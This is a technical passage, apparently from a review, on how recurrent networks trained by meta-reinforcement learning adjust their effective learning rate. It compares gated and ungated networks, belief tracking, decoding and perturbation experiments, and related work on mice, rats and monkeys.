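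Wang and Kurth-Nelson projected the network's hidden state onto its first two principal components and followed it from trial 1 to trial 100. The state drifted as outcomes accumulated, and its position at trial 100 depended on the payoff probabilities. This is consistent with a network that integrates evidence about the arms. But the projection does not show whether the state was moving along a line attractor, approaching one of two separate fixed points or still drifting slowly when the episode ended. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a search for fixed points and the eigenvalues around them.

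### A learning rate that changes with volatility

Wang and Kurth-Nelson's second simulation used a two-armed bandit that Behrens and colleagues had designed for people. Stable and volatile periods each lasted 100 trials. In stable periods, the arms' payoff probabilities stayed at 0.75 and 0.25. In volatile periods, they were 0.8 and 0.2 and swapped every 25 trials. In the original experiment, people learned faster in the volatile periods, and activity in the dorsal cingulate cortex, a prefrontal region, followed the volatility estimated by a Bayesian model.

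With its weights frozen, the agent also learned faster in volatile periods. To measure this, the researchers fitted the delta rule to its choices in a sliding window of ten trials. Earlier trials affected the fit only through the value estimate they had built up. As a check, the researchers fitted choices from a simulated delta-rule agent and recovered its true learning rate without bias. The network's learning rates are therefore effective learning rates, inferred from its behaviour without looking at the hidden state.

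During training, volatile periods favored fast learning both because the arms swapped often and because each outcome was reliable. The better arm always gave a reward, the worse one never did, and they swapped with probability 0.2 on each trial. A single outcome therefore showed which arm was currently better, and earlier outcomes added nothing. In stable periods, with reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, a single outcome was weak evidence but stayed informative because the arms did not swap. The agent may have learned to respond to the reliability of outcomes as well as to the frequency of swaps. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report qualitatively similar results after training in an environment that did not link the two.

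The paper reports that 37 ± 1% of units, or about 18 in a 48-unit network, "explicitly tracked the changing volatility". The researchers regressed each unit's activity in an episode on the true volatility (coded as 0 or 1), the previous reward, the next action and the current payoff probability. They counted a unit as tracking volatility if its volatility coefficient differed significantly from zero after a correction for the number of units. They also decoded the Bayesian model's volatility estimate from all the units together, but did not report a unit that encoded the learning rate.

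Volatility and the learning rate rise and fall together in this task, so a unit that follows one will usually correlate with the other. In the regression within episodes, a unit whose activity drifted over the episode could also appear to track volatility, because each test episode switched between stable and volatile only once, at the halfway point. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also compared different episodes at the same trial, which removes this problem.

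The hidden state very likely contains information about volatility, for the same reason that the agents with four and forty tries had to differ in more than their value estimates. As in that case, the network does not need separate units for the extra information.

### When learning does not pay

Meta-reinforcement learning can also produce an agent that ignores its outcomes. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used a bandit in which one arm always returns 0. The other arm's average reward varies between episodes, with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and its individual rewards vary around that average with standard deviation σₗ. Each episode lasts T trials, called the agent's lifetime. In their analysis, the agent tries the uncertain arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks better.

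Each exploratory pull loses 1 unit of reward on average, so exploration is worthwhile only if the agent is likely enough to discover a good arm and has enough trials left to use it. With T = 100 and σₚ = σₗ = 1, two exploratory pulls are best and increase expected lifetime reward by about 2.3. If σₗ is 10, no amount of exploration is worthwhile. Twenty-five pulls would lose 25 on average, and using the information would recover only about 0.15. Exploration is also not worthwhile if σₚ is 0.5, however precise the rewards are, because the uncertain arm is too rarely the better one.

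Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM agents across a grid of these conditions, and the agents explored about as much as the theory predicted. Where learning was not worthwhile, the agents always chose the certain arm, even in test episodes where the other arm was better, so their effective learning rate was zero. Near the boundary where learning becomes worthwhile, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some explored and learned, while others never tried the uncertain arm, so the task and architecture do not always determine whether a network's effective learning rate is above zero.

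The hidden states also differed between the regimes. In a network that learned, the state moved to one of two regions, depending on which arm was better, while in a network that did not learn, it moved to the same region in both cases. Lange and Sprekeler interpret these regions as fixed points, two in the first network and one in the second. Their evidence is plots of the principal components, averaged over 100 episodes, and they are suitably cautious, writing that the dynamics "appear" to have two attractors.

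The term "fixed point" applies only loosely here, because the network's input includes a timestamp that rises on every trial and so is never constant. Apart from the timestamp, the input becomes constant once the agent commits to the certain arm, because each trial then brings the same action and a reward of 0. The agent learns nothing more about the other arm, and we expect its state to settle. If it commits to the uncertain arm, rewards keep varying, so its state can stay near one point only if the network's dynamics damp the effect of those rewards. Such damping would be sensible in a task where the better arm never changes, but it would make the agent slow to switch in a reversal task.

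### From frozen weights to mice

It is hard to freeze an animal's synapses the way one can freeze a network's weights, and the results of an experiment that alters dopamine can have more than one explanation. In one experiment that Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated, rats chose between a small certain reward and a large uncertain one. Blocking dopamine activity whenever the uncertain lever gave a reward made the rats choose it less often. The standard explanation is that dopamine changes synapses. Wang and Kurth-Nelson built a version of their agent that received the prediction error as an input, and lowered this input whenever the uncertain arm gave a reward. The agent's preference shifted in a similar way, although its weights stayed fixed. The rats' shift therefore does not by itself show that their synapses changed during the task.

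In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) approached the question more directly by blocking synaptic plasticity and neural activity in separate experiments. Their mice licked a left or right spout for water. The spouts received new rewards with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.525 and 0.175, and the probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials. A reward stayed at its spout until the mouse collected it.

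Hattori and colleagues trained five artificial agents on the same task as their mice. Each agent had 50 tanh units for choosing actions (the actor) and 50 for estimating future reward (the critic). The weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials. Tanh units have no gates, and the action and reward inputs were active for only one time step after each choice. The actor therefore had to carry the outcome to the next choice through its recurrent connections.

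Each trial for these networks randomly lasted four or five time steps. If a network stored its value along a single slow direction with an eigenvalue of 0.924, it would keep about 73% of the value over a four-step trial and 67% over a five-step one. Its learning rate per trial would then be 0.27 or 0.33, depending only on trial length. A good line attractor between outcomes would remove this difference. Hattori and colleagues did not compute fixed points or eigenvalues, so we do not know which solution their networks learned.

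Delta-rule models with different learning rates for rewards and failures, and with forgetting for the unchosen side, fitted the behavior of both mice and networks well. The model for the networks needed an extra term because the networks tended to alternate between the spouts regardless of reward. Alternating helps in this task because an uncollected reward stays at the spout, but the mice did not take advantage of this.

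The researchers blocked plasticity with a light-activated protein that inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme neurons need to strengthen their synapses. They applied the light to the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal area that carries value signals, for three seconds after every choice. Over 30 training sessions, five mice treated this way learned to use their reward history more slowly than five control mice. The same light had no detectable effect on the choices of another five mice that had already mastered the task. Plasticity in this area was therefore important for learning the trial-by-trial strategy but apparently not for using it.

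Silencing the area had the opposite pattern. In six trained mice, the researchers suppressed orbitofrontal activity on about 13% of trials, from soon after one outcome until the next choice. Past rewards then had little influence on that choice, and the mice relied more on their habitual bias toward one side. Silencing 30% of an artificial agent's units just before a choice likewise reduced its use of past outcomes.

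These results support the two-loop account, but they are weaker evidence than a test that freezes all of a network's weights. The inhibitor leaves other forms of plasticity intact, including short-term changes in transmitter release, and the researchers applied it to only one area. After the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on one trial, the mice's use of reward history largely recovered on the following trials. If orbitofrontal activity had been the only store of the values, silencing it for several seconds should have erased them. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other brain regions help to maintain the values.

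The team also decoded action values from the activity of orbitofrontal neurons and of the artificial units. They decoded changes from one trial to the next because two slowly varying signals can appear correlated by chance, a risk that also applies to regressions of unit activity on volatility. As training progressed, both the combination of neurons that carried the values and the mouse's strategy became more stable from session to session. The values came from a delta-rule model fitted to behaviour, but decoding them does not show that either the mice or the networks use the delta rule.

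### A value or a belief

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible hidden state of the task and derives its reward estimates from those probabilities. The phase portrait of the trained two-stage agent in the last section looked more like this kind of model than like value learning. Wang and Kurth-Nelson found another sign of this in a task where only one of two targets gave rewards and the targets switched roles without warning. After an outcome on one target showed that the roles had switched, the agent also changed its reward prediction for the other target before trying it again. A basic delta rule updates only the chosen option, so it would leave that prediction unchanged.

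Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a network that learns only to predict reward will develop beliefs. They trained GRU networks to estimate future reward in simple conditioning tasks, in which an odour signals a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later and the animal makes no choices. The reward always came in one version of the task and was omitted on 10% of trials in another. In the second version, the longer an ideal observer goes without a reward, the more confident it grows that the trial is unrewarded. After 2.8 seconds it is certain, and it goes back to believing that it is waiting for the next odour. This waiting belief is a fixed point because it stays the same until that odour arrives.

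Most of the trained networks also had a single fixed point, which corresponded to waiting. When no reward followed an odour, the networks trained on the second version returned to this point soon after the last possible reward time. All the networks trained on the first version took longer, which is reasonable because their training never included a missing reward and so did not determine how they should respond to one.

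In a third task, which had blocks of small and large rewards, the networks had one fixed point and a slow region that looked like a second, each corresponding to waiting in one kind of block. With enough time and no input, the activity always returned to the fixed point, but the two waiting states remained distinct for as long as any delay in the training data. As in Sussillo and Barak's memory network, what matters is how long a state lasts compared with the task.

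Hennig and colleagues also show why decoding is a weak test for beliefs. A linear readout of a trained 50-unit network explained 61% of the variance of the beliefs in the first version of the odour task and 67% in the second, but it already explained 38% and 41% before training. A large random network responds to its recent inputs in so many ways that a readout can reconstruct many quantities from it. The dynamics distinguished trained networks from random ones much better. Activity in the best random network with a trained readout took about 200 time steps to return to the fixed point after an odour, compared with 15 for the ideal belief.

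A network can estimate values accurately without representing the full belief. Networks with two units predicted reward well in a task whose Bayesian description has 25 states, but the beliefs were harder to decode from them. When the task involves no choices, the correct value is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so many different beliefs give the same value. A small network can represent some of these beliefs the same way, as long as its later predictions remain accurate.

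A stricter test is whether the network and the Bayesian agent carry out equivalent computations. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) treat both as state machines, whose current state and input determine their next state and output. Machine A simulates machine B if a single map translates every state of B into a state of A, so that the same inputs always lead to matching states and outputs. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent. For real networks the match can only be approximate, so the researchers trained a small network to learn the map and measured the remaining errors.

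The LSTM agents that Mikulik and colleagues trained earned almost exactly as much in two-armed bandits as the optimal agents, and the optimal agents could simulate them well. When the trained agents simulated the optimal ones, they sometimes failed to reproduce the correct outputs. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary detail in the trained networks' states. An optimal agent that predicts the tosses of a biased coin is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter. A trained network may be in two different states, and no map can translate the optimal agent's one state into both.

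The same kind of leftover detail could explain why the two-stage agent's updates varied even when its preference and its input were the same. A fixed learning rate would also make the order of outcomes matter. From an estimate of 0.5 with α = 0.2, a win, a loss and a win lead to 0.584, while a loss followed by two wins leads to 0.616. This difference is an error if the arms never change, but if they do, recent outcomes should count for more, so an ideal belief also depends on their order.

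*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to changing bandits, in which each arm switches between two payoff probabilities. It compared two kinds of agent, both with a recurrent layer followed by a narrow "bottleneck" layer. The standard agent was trained entirely on the reward objective. In the other agent, the layers up to the bottleneck learned to predict the next reward and observation, and a separate network learned to choose actions from the bottleneck's activity.

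Both kinds of agent earned close to the optimal reward in the ordinary and the changing two-armed bandits. The researchers could not reliably map the Bayesian states onto either agent's recurrent layer, which shows that this layer remained far from a minimal belief. The predictive agent's bottleneck came closest to the Bayesian states. The standard agent had a bottleneck of the same size, so the narrow layer cannot fully explain this. Training the predictive agent's recurrent layer on the reward objective as well did not bring the bottleneck any closer overall, which suggests that prediction produced most of the improvement.

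In these bandit studies, the agents therefore seem to track something close to a belief rather than a value, but they also store extra information about how they arrived at that belief. Training is unlikely to remove this information if it does not reduce their reward, so finding many dimensions in a trained agent's activity does not show that the task needed all of them.

### What a learning rate describes in a belief tracker

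An agent that tracks beliefs still has an effective learning rate, because that rate is defined using only the agent's reward estimates and the outcomes. Wang and Kurth-Nelson could therefore fit the delta rule to a network that nobody had designed to use it.

This number needs careful interpretation because, even for an ideal agent, the learning rate depends on the outcome and on how the rate is defined. In one of the volatile training periods, the better arm always pays and the arms swap with probability 0.2 per trial. If the left arm has just paid, an ideal agent expects a reward from it with probability 0.8. If the arm pays again, the expectation stays at 0.8, so the effective learning rate is 0. If it doesn't pay, the expectation falls to 0.2, a change of −0.6 for an error of −0.8, so the rate is 0.75. The definition based on fixed points gives a rate of 1 for the same failure, because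 repeated failures would keep the expectation at 0.2 and the first one has already moved it there.

All three figures are correct. A rate of 1 means that the agent forgets everything before the last outcome, while 0 and 0.75 show how far its prediction moves after an expected and a surprising outcome, respectively. A delta rule fitted to ten trials combines such updates into one rate, which is useful for comparing stable with volatile periods but hides the difference between outcomes and does not explain why the rate changes. To predict the agent's learning rate in a new environment, we would need to know its beliefs about swaps and the reliability of rewards.

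Some learning depends very little on the size of the prediction error. Kuo and colleagues designed an "oracle" bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. The eleventh gives a very small reward that indicates the number of the best arm, so 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. After receiving 0.3, a delta rule would move its estimate for the eleventh arm towards that value and learn nothing about arm 3, whereas a belief tracker would choose arm 3 on the next trial. The standard agent learned to try the eleventh arm first but did not use the information consistently. The agent with predictive training learned the optimal strategy.

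A learning rate also doesn't describe how an agent decides what to try. Tuzsus and colleagues compared trained networks with 31 people on a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drifted over 300 trials. The best type of network, an LSTM with noise in its computations, earned about as much as the people. But the people, unlike the networks, were more likely to choose an option when they were uncertain about it. The networks were also more likely than the people to repeat their earlier choices regardless of reward. To capture these differences, the researchers had to add terms for uncertainty and repetition to the choice rule, which is separate from the rule that updates the values.

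## Where a changing learning rate can be found in a gated network

The agent that learned faster in volatile periods had frozen weights, so its hidden state must have helped to set its learning rate. If any trained network has a unit that encodes its learning rate, a gated network is a good place to look for it, because each gate already sets how much of a unit's old activity the network replaces.

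### A gate as a learning rate

If g stands for 1 − z and h̃ for the candidate activity, the tiny networks' GRU update becomes

h ← (1 − g)h + g·h̃.

The gate g is the fraction of its old activity h that a unit replaces with the candidate h̃, so the update is h ← h + g(h̃ − h). This is the delta rule with the candidate as the target and g as the learning rate. If a single unit's activity is the estimate and its candidate equals the outcome, the effective learning rate is g. The network recomputes g at every step by passing a weighted sum of the input and the units' activities through a logistic function, so g can change while the weights stay fixed.

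The candidate usually depends on the unit's own activity, so it moves as the unit updates. Suppose that near a fixed point, a small rise in h raises the candidate by s times as much. Each step then multiplies a displacement from that point by 1 − g(1 − s), where g is the gate, so the learning rate near the point is g(1 − s). With g = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the unit loses 10% of a displacement per step, and the gate value is five times the learning rate.

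With several units, the estimate depends on all their gates at once. In the networks of Foucault and colleagues, the prediction p is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the activities, so one observation changes the logit of p by

Σ wᵢgᵢ(h̃ᵢ − hᵢ),

where wᵢ is the readout weight of unit i. Let two units start at 0 with readout weights of 2 and 1, so that p = 0.5. If their gates are 0.1 and 0.4 and both candidates are 0.5, the logit rises by 0.3 and p rises to 0.574. If the observation was a 1, the prediction error was 0.5 and the effective learning rate is 0.15, which matches neither gate. With a candidate of −0.25 for the second unit, the two contributions would cancel and the rate would be zero, although both gates had the same values as before.

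Gates also store nothing from one time step to the next. As Foucault and colleagues pointed out to their reviewers, one can substitute the formulas for the gates into the update and describe the network by its hidden state alone. If a gate opens wider after a run of surprising outcomes, the units' activities must carry the record of that run.

### Predicting a sequence whose odds change

Foucault and colleagues trained networks to predict sequences of 0s and 1s. The task resembles watching one arm of a bandit, although the networks made no choices and received no rewards. The probability of a 1 stays constant until a change point, which occurs with probability 1/75 at each step, and then jumps to a new value anywhere between 0 and 1. Each sequence has 380 observations. The researchers trained 20 networks of each type, froze their weights and tested them on new sequences.

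Most of the networks had 11 units. The gated networks averaged 99% on a scale where a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0% and a Bayesian agent that knows the rules of the task scores 100%. Compared with the gated networks, a delta rule with a learning rate tuned to the task fell ten times as far short of the Bayesian agent, and an agent that kept slowly fading counts of 0s and 1s fell five times as far short.

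The researchers ran the networks on 10,000 sequences with change points at the same steps and averaged the effective learning rate at each step over the sequences. The gated networks' effective learning rate peaked after each change point and then fell. The peaks came at the same time as the Bayesian agent's and were almost the same height. With the fading counts, the rate changed only slightly.

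People also learn faster when they suspect a change, and they can report how sure they are of an estimate, so a model of human learning has to reproduce both abilities. However, their learning rates often differ from the optimal ones, and they don't always revise their estimates after an observation. Foucault and colleagues acknowledge that a near-optimal network therefore matches human learning only roughly.

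The researchers also trained networks that each lacked one component. Without gates, every unit replaced all its activity at every step, and the shortfall from the Bayesian agent was six times as large as the full network's. The learning rate had lower and earlier peaks, and it was higher between changes. Networks that had gates but no connections between different units showed the same distortions, and their shortfall was four times as large as the full network's. In those networks, each gate could respond only to the observation and to its own unit's activity. A network this small therefore needed both gates and connections between units to adjust its learning rate well.

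These comparisons show what each kind of network can learn, but not whether a trained gated network uses its gates, because the researchers trained the ungated networks from scratch instead of disabling the gates in a working network. They also fixed g at 1 in the ungated networks. A smaller fixed value would have let each unit forget slowly, which might have narrowed the difference between the two kinds of network.

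A further objection in the published reviews was that the experiments could not show that gating is necessary, because large ungated networks can match gated ones with enough training. Foucault and colleagues agreed and added an ungated network with 1,000 units, which reached 97.6%. They estimated from how performance grew with size that an ungated network would need more than 10,000 units to match 11 gated ones. Three gated units were enough to reach 99% of the performance of larger gated networks. Gating therefore seems to make an adaptive learning rate possible with far fewer units than an ungated network needs.

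### Reading precision from the activity

A Bayesian agent's learning rate depends on how sure it is of its estimate. The agent holds a probability distribution over how likely a 1 is, and Foucault and colleagues define precision as minus the logarithm of that distribution's standard deviation. When precision is low, the next observation should move the estimate further, just as an agent learns faster after four tries than after forty.

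The researchers used linear regression to look for precision in the gated networks, finding the weighted sum of the 11 activities that best matched the Bayesian agent's precision. Although the networks were scored only on their predictions during training, the decoded precision had a median correlation of 0.82 with the Bayesian value on new sequences. Its median correlation with the network's own learning rate at the next step was −0.79, compared with −0.88 in the Bayesian agent.

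Such correlations can mislead because precision depends partly on the estimate. Suppose an agent starts by treating every probability as equally likely and ignores the possibility that the probability changes. Its distribution has a standard deviation of 0.14 after observing five 1s in ten observations, but 0.08 if all ten are 1s. A decoder could therefore recover some of the precision from the prediction alone.

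In the ungated networks, the decoded precision depended largely on the prediction. Foucault and colleagues computed the mutual information between the two, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. Its median was 5.2 in the ungated networks, 0.7 in the gated ones and 0.6 in the Bayesian agent. A gated network could make the same prediction with different degrees of precision. The researchers showed one such network a run of 1s after three different histories and compared moments at which the predictions should have been about equal. The lower the precision, the further the prediction moved over the next three steps.

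In a harder task, the chance of each symbol depended on the symbol before it. A network had to estimate how often a 0 follows a 0 and how often a 1 follows a 1, and the two probabilities changed independently. Regression on the network's 11 units recovered both estimates, with median correlations of 0.97, and the precision of each, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76. The regression results would look the same whether the network kept each of these four quantities in a separate unit or mixed them across all 11.

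In another version of this task, the two probabilities always changed together, so a long run of 1s after a period in which 1s had rarely repeated suggested that both had changed. Gated networks trained on this version revised their prediction of what follows a 0 without seeing any 0s during the run, and they revised it more than networks trained on probabilities that changed independently. The effective learning rate cannot describe this update, because there was no outcome to compare with that prediction, and so no prediction error.

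Other trained agents represent uncertainty less accurately. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) derived uncertainty estimates from the recurrent states of agents trained to earn rewards, and found that the estimates were overconfident. Part of the overconfidence may come from the method, which applies a Bayesian approximation to agents that are not Bayesian. The training objective may also matter, since Foucault and colleagues' networks learned to predict every observation, and Kuo and colleagues attributed most of the belief-like structure in their agents to predictive training.

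### Pushing the hidden state

A quantity that researchers can decode from a network may have no effect on what the network does next. To test whether precision affected the learning rate, Foucault and colleagues altered the hidden state mid-sequence and measured the learning rate at the next observation. Each alteration changed the decoded precision by a chosen amount without changing the current prediction, and all the alterations had the same total size.

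A three-unit example shows how this is possible. Suppose the prediction depends only on unit 1, and the decoded precision is 0.6 times the activity of unit 1 plus 0.8 times that of unit 2. Adding (0, 0.5, 0.87) to the state raises the precision by 0.4, and adding (0, −0.5, 0.87) lowers it by 0.4. Both pushes have a length of about 1, and neither changes the prediction. Unit 3 affects neither readout, so the experimenter can use it to adjust the length.

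The researchers applied such pushes at 1,000 points in the test sequences, changing precision by five different amounts. In the gated networks, the lower the precision after the push, the higher the next learning rate, and larger changes in precision had larger effects. The relationship disappeared in networks that lacked gates, connections between units or trained recurrent weights.

All the pushes were the same size, so disturbing the network cannot by itself explain the effect. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* uses a similar control in a planning network, comparing stimulation along a meaningful direction with equally strong stimulation along a random one.

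The pushes are good evidence that the decoded direction influences the learning rate, but other directions may influence it too. A push can also move the state to combinations of activity that never occur during the task, where the gates may respond unusually. Because a push generally changes many units at once, the experiment cannot show that any one of them is responsible.

### From a direction to a unit

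A linear decoder can recover a quantity perfectly even when no unit represents that quantity alone. Let E be an estimate and P its precision, and suppose they vary independently with equal variance. Unit a carries 0.6E + 0.8P, and unit b carries 0.8E − 0.6P. Since 0.8a − 0.6b = P, a linear decoder recovers precision without error. Unit a has a correlation of 0.8 with precision, so a regression would identify it as a precision unit. But silencing it would also damage the estimate, because E = 0.6a + 0.8b.

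Linear decoding can therefore show that a population carries a quantity related to the learning rate. Researchers need a regression on a single unit's activity to show that the unit follows this quantity. They have to disable the unit and find that the learning rate no longer adapts to show that the network needs it. If the estimate also gets worse, as it would in the two-unit example, the unit's role is not specific to the learning rate.

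Foucault and colleagues tested only populations of units, whereas Wang and Kurth-Nelson examined single units and found many whose activity tracked volatility. But if a network mixes its variables as in the two-unit example, a regression will pick out many units even when none has a special role.

Real neurons can mix variables in this way. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026), rats learned a rule about how food sites ran out and refilled. Individual neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex carried information about both the structure of the task and the value of the options. Learning the rule changed the population's dynamics, which altered how values were updated from rewards. A search for a dedicated learning-rate cell could easily miss this change, because it depended on the dynamics of neurons that carry mixed signals.

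The units whose activity correlates most with a variable may not be the ones whose removal most affects performance. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) describes a network trained to discriminate stimuli, in which some units became active one after another, like the "time cells" found in brains. Removing any single unit had no significant effect on accuracy, and the two units whose removal reduced it most were not part of the sequence. This task did not involve a learning rate, but the same mismatch could arise in one that does. A weak effect from removing one unit is also ambiguous, because a network can depend on a group of units yet cope with the loss of any one of them.

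Disabling directions avoids some of these problems. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes such a test for a GRU agent that normally explores a maze for about 250 steps before settling on a route to the goal. Inserting the hidden state of a settled agent at the start of an episode should let the agent skip this exploration. Before inserting the state, the experimenter randomises either a few directions that seem to encode the route or all the others. If the route depends on those few directions, randomising them should bring back the slow exploration, while randomising the others should not.

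A similar experiment could randomise the precision direction in a prediction network just after a change point and check whether the learning rate still peaks. Holding one gate at its average value would test the role of a single unit more directly. None of the experiments described here shows that a network needs one particular unit to adjust its learning rate.

### What else rises with the learning rate

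Volatility is only one of several quantities that rise and fall with the learning rate, so it is also hard to say what a unit or direction encodes. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) derives an exact Bayesian update for changing environments. The new belief is a mixture of two beliefs, one that assumes no change and one that starts afresh from the latest observation. The weight on starting afresh is

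γ = mS/(1 + mS), with m = p_c/(1 − p_c).

Here p_c is the probability of a change at each step. The surprise S is the probability of the observation if a change has just occurred, divided by its probability under the current belief. If p_c is 0.2, an unremarkable observation with S = 1 gives γ = 0.2. If p_c is 1/75, as in Foucault and colleagues' task, S must be 18.5 for γ to reach 0.2. A unit that tracked γ would therefore tend to correlate with both volatility and surprise, and a unit that tracked only one of them would tend to correlate with γ.

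Uncertainty adds to the problem because it rises after a likely change. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* reviews a model in which evidence of a change raises the learning rate at once. The same evidence also leaves the agent less certain of its new belief, which keeps the rate high on the following trials. A unit that stays active for several trials after a surprise could be following uncertainty or just responding slowly to something else.

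The reliability of the evidence also matters. The mice in *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* had to judge both what was happening and how reliable their sensory information was. They changed their waiting times within the first trial after a change of context, before any reward could reveal the change. Recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning learned near-optimal solutions to the same task. In such a task, a unit that seems to track volatility might instead track reliability.

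The timing of a measurement can rule out some of these explanations. Foucault and colleagues decoded precision before the next observation arrived, so the correlation between precision and the next learning rate cannot reflect surprise at that observation, although it could still reflect surprise at earlier ones. To separate surprise from volatility, researchers could compare the network's responses to equally surprising outcomes in stable and volatile blocks.

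A network's hidden state can also store the learning rate of an agent whose choices it predicts. In *Excessive Flexibility?*, Katahira (2025) simulated 100 value-learning agents on a reversal task, half with a learning rate of α = 0.1 and half with α = 0.9, and trained a single GRU network to predict all their choices. The network's predictions differed from an agent's true choice probabilities for about the first 20 trials of a session. After that, it tracked both slow and fast learners with the same weights. Its average error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, was below 0.01 per trial. A single value-learning model fitted to all the agents had an intermediate learning rate and an error of about 0.05.

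The network's activity evidently came to encode how fast each agent learned, based on the agent's early choices. The network has to store something about the rate because the same weights must produce different rates for different agents. Katahira found that the two groups' learning rates had to differ by about 0.4 before this adaptation improved the predictions. The network could also adapt to how consistently an agent chose the higher-valued option, so testing whether a unit tracks learning rate or consistency would require varying them independently.

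### Learning rates that adapt without gates

A network can adjust its learning rate to volatility without gates and without training on changing reward probabilities. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained ungated networks on two-armed bandits with fixed reward probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. They added independent random noise to each unit's activity at every step. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on a stable bandit, with a probability of 0.8 for the better arm, and on a volatile one whose probabilities reversed every 25 trials.

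When fitted with a delta rule, the noisy networks had a higher learning rate in the volatile bandit than in the stable one. The LSTM agent in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) showed the same pattern, but only after training on episodes with different levels of volatility. Networks without noise did not adjust their learning rate and performed much worse than the noisy networks in the volatile bandit.

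Findling and Wyart attribute the difference to how noise interacts with the network's attractors. Noise affected the network's choice signal more when the hidden state made a larger update. An unexpected failure causes a large update and therefore more noise, which can help move the state out of the attractor for the arm that used to be better. Trained networks took longer to follow a reversal when the researchers removed the noise.

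An adaptive learning rate is therefore not enough to show that a network stores an estimate of volatility or precision. But each fitted rate in this experiment covers a whole condition, so the rates do not show whether the noisy networks' learning rates have the brief peaks that Foucault and colleagues measured after each change point.

Other ungated networks can learn bandit tasks through their activity. Hattori and colleagues used ordinary tanh units, and *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) reports that networks simpler than LSTMs and GRUs can exploit the relation between the two arms' payoffs. It is not yet clear how the dynamics of these simpler networks produce this learning.

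The effect of removing noise also depended on how Findling and Wyart had trained the network. When they trained networks directly on the volatile bandit, both the noisy and the noise-free ones adjusted their learning rate, and removing the noise from the noisy ones improved their performance. The same ablation had opposite effects in networks with the same architecture. So even if disabling a unit stopped one network from adjusting its learning rate, researchers would have to repeat the test in differently trained networks before generalizing.

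## Reversal learning in monkeys and networks: movement within a trial

Most of the bandit networks described so far took only a few steps per trial, and the small ones fitted to monkeys' choices took just one. A real trial lasts seconds, during which the animal fixes its gaze, sees two options, moves its eyes and waits for a reward. Each of these events changes the activity of its neurons, and any record of past outcomes has to persist through these changes. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025), Kim, Chow and Averbeck examine how that record persists in the same monkeys and in networks trained on a similar task.

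### The monkeys and the networks

The recordings came from *Prefrontal cortex predicts state switches during reversal learning* (Bartolo and Averbeck, 2020). Two monkeys completed eight sessions of 24 blocks, with 80 trials per block. The reward probabilities were again 70% and 30%, and swapped once per block, during the middle 20 trials. Electrodes in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex recorded 573 to 1,023 neurons per session.

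Kim and colleagues also trained 40 networks on trials lasting 500 milliseconds. Each unit had a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so without the recurrent connections its activity would shrink more than ten-billionfold over a trial. Any memory that lasted from one trial to the next therefore had to come from those connections. After each choice, the network received one of four input patterns, one for each combination of choice and outcome. It therefore didn't have to combine the two signals itself, which the two-unit copy of the mouse-task network could not do.

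The networks learned by imitating a target sequence of choices. After a network had completed a block, a Bayesian model that was given the reward odds used all the network's choices and outcomes to infer when the odds had swapped. The training algorithm then adjusted the weights so that the network would keep choosing the initially better option until four trials after the inferred swap, then choose the other option for the rest of the block. Earlier studies had found that monkeys also switch abruptly, a few trials after the odds swap. The trained networks switched at about the same times as the monkeys, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the training target was designed to produce that match.

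### An axis for reversal

To follow one variable through hundreds of neurons, Kim and colleagues used targeted dimensionality reduction, a method from Mante and colleagues' study of moving dots. It starts with a separate regression for each neuron i at each time t within the trial:

yᵢ(t, k) = Σᵥ βᵢᵥ(t)zᵥ(k) + constant.

Here y is the neuron's spike count on trial k, and the z's are seven task variables, including the choice, the outcome and the reversal probability. For any one variable, the coefficients β of all the neurons form a vector that changes over the trial. The method takes this vector at the moment when it is longest and makes it perpendicular to the vectors for the other variables. This gives an axis w, and the projection x = w·y reduces the activity of the whole population to one number at each moment.

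"Reversal probability" here means the probability, computed after the fact, that the switch happened on that trial. It therefore peaks at the switch and then falls, whereas a belief that the odds have already swapped would stay high. The activity x along the reversal axis had the expected peak in both monkeys and networks, rising over the trials before the animal or network changed its choice and declining afterwards. Activity along the choice axis moved steadily from one preference to the other.

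### Adding up the outcomes

If a line attractor stores the evidence, each outcome should push the state along it, and the state should stay there until the next outcome. Kim and colleagues expressed this as a reward integration equation,

x(k+1) = x(k) + R±(k),

where x(k) is the reversal activity at a chosen moment of trial k, such as the appearance of the options. R₊ is the update after a reward and R₋ the update after a failure. The researchers estimated both by averaging the change in x from one trial to the next over all blocks, separately for each trial position relative to the switch. To predict a block, they took the measured activity on the first trial and added the appropriate update after every outcome.

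They describe the agreement between predicted and actual activity as good, and the correlation was about equally high whichever moment of the trial they used. Failures generally raised the reversal activity on the next trial and rewards lowered it, as expected from a network that integrates evidence for a reversal.

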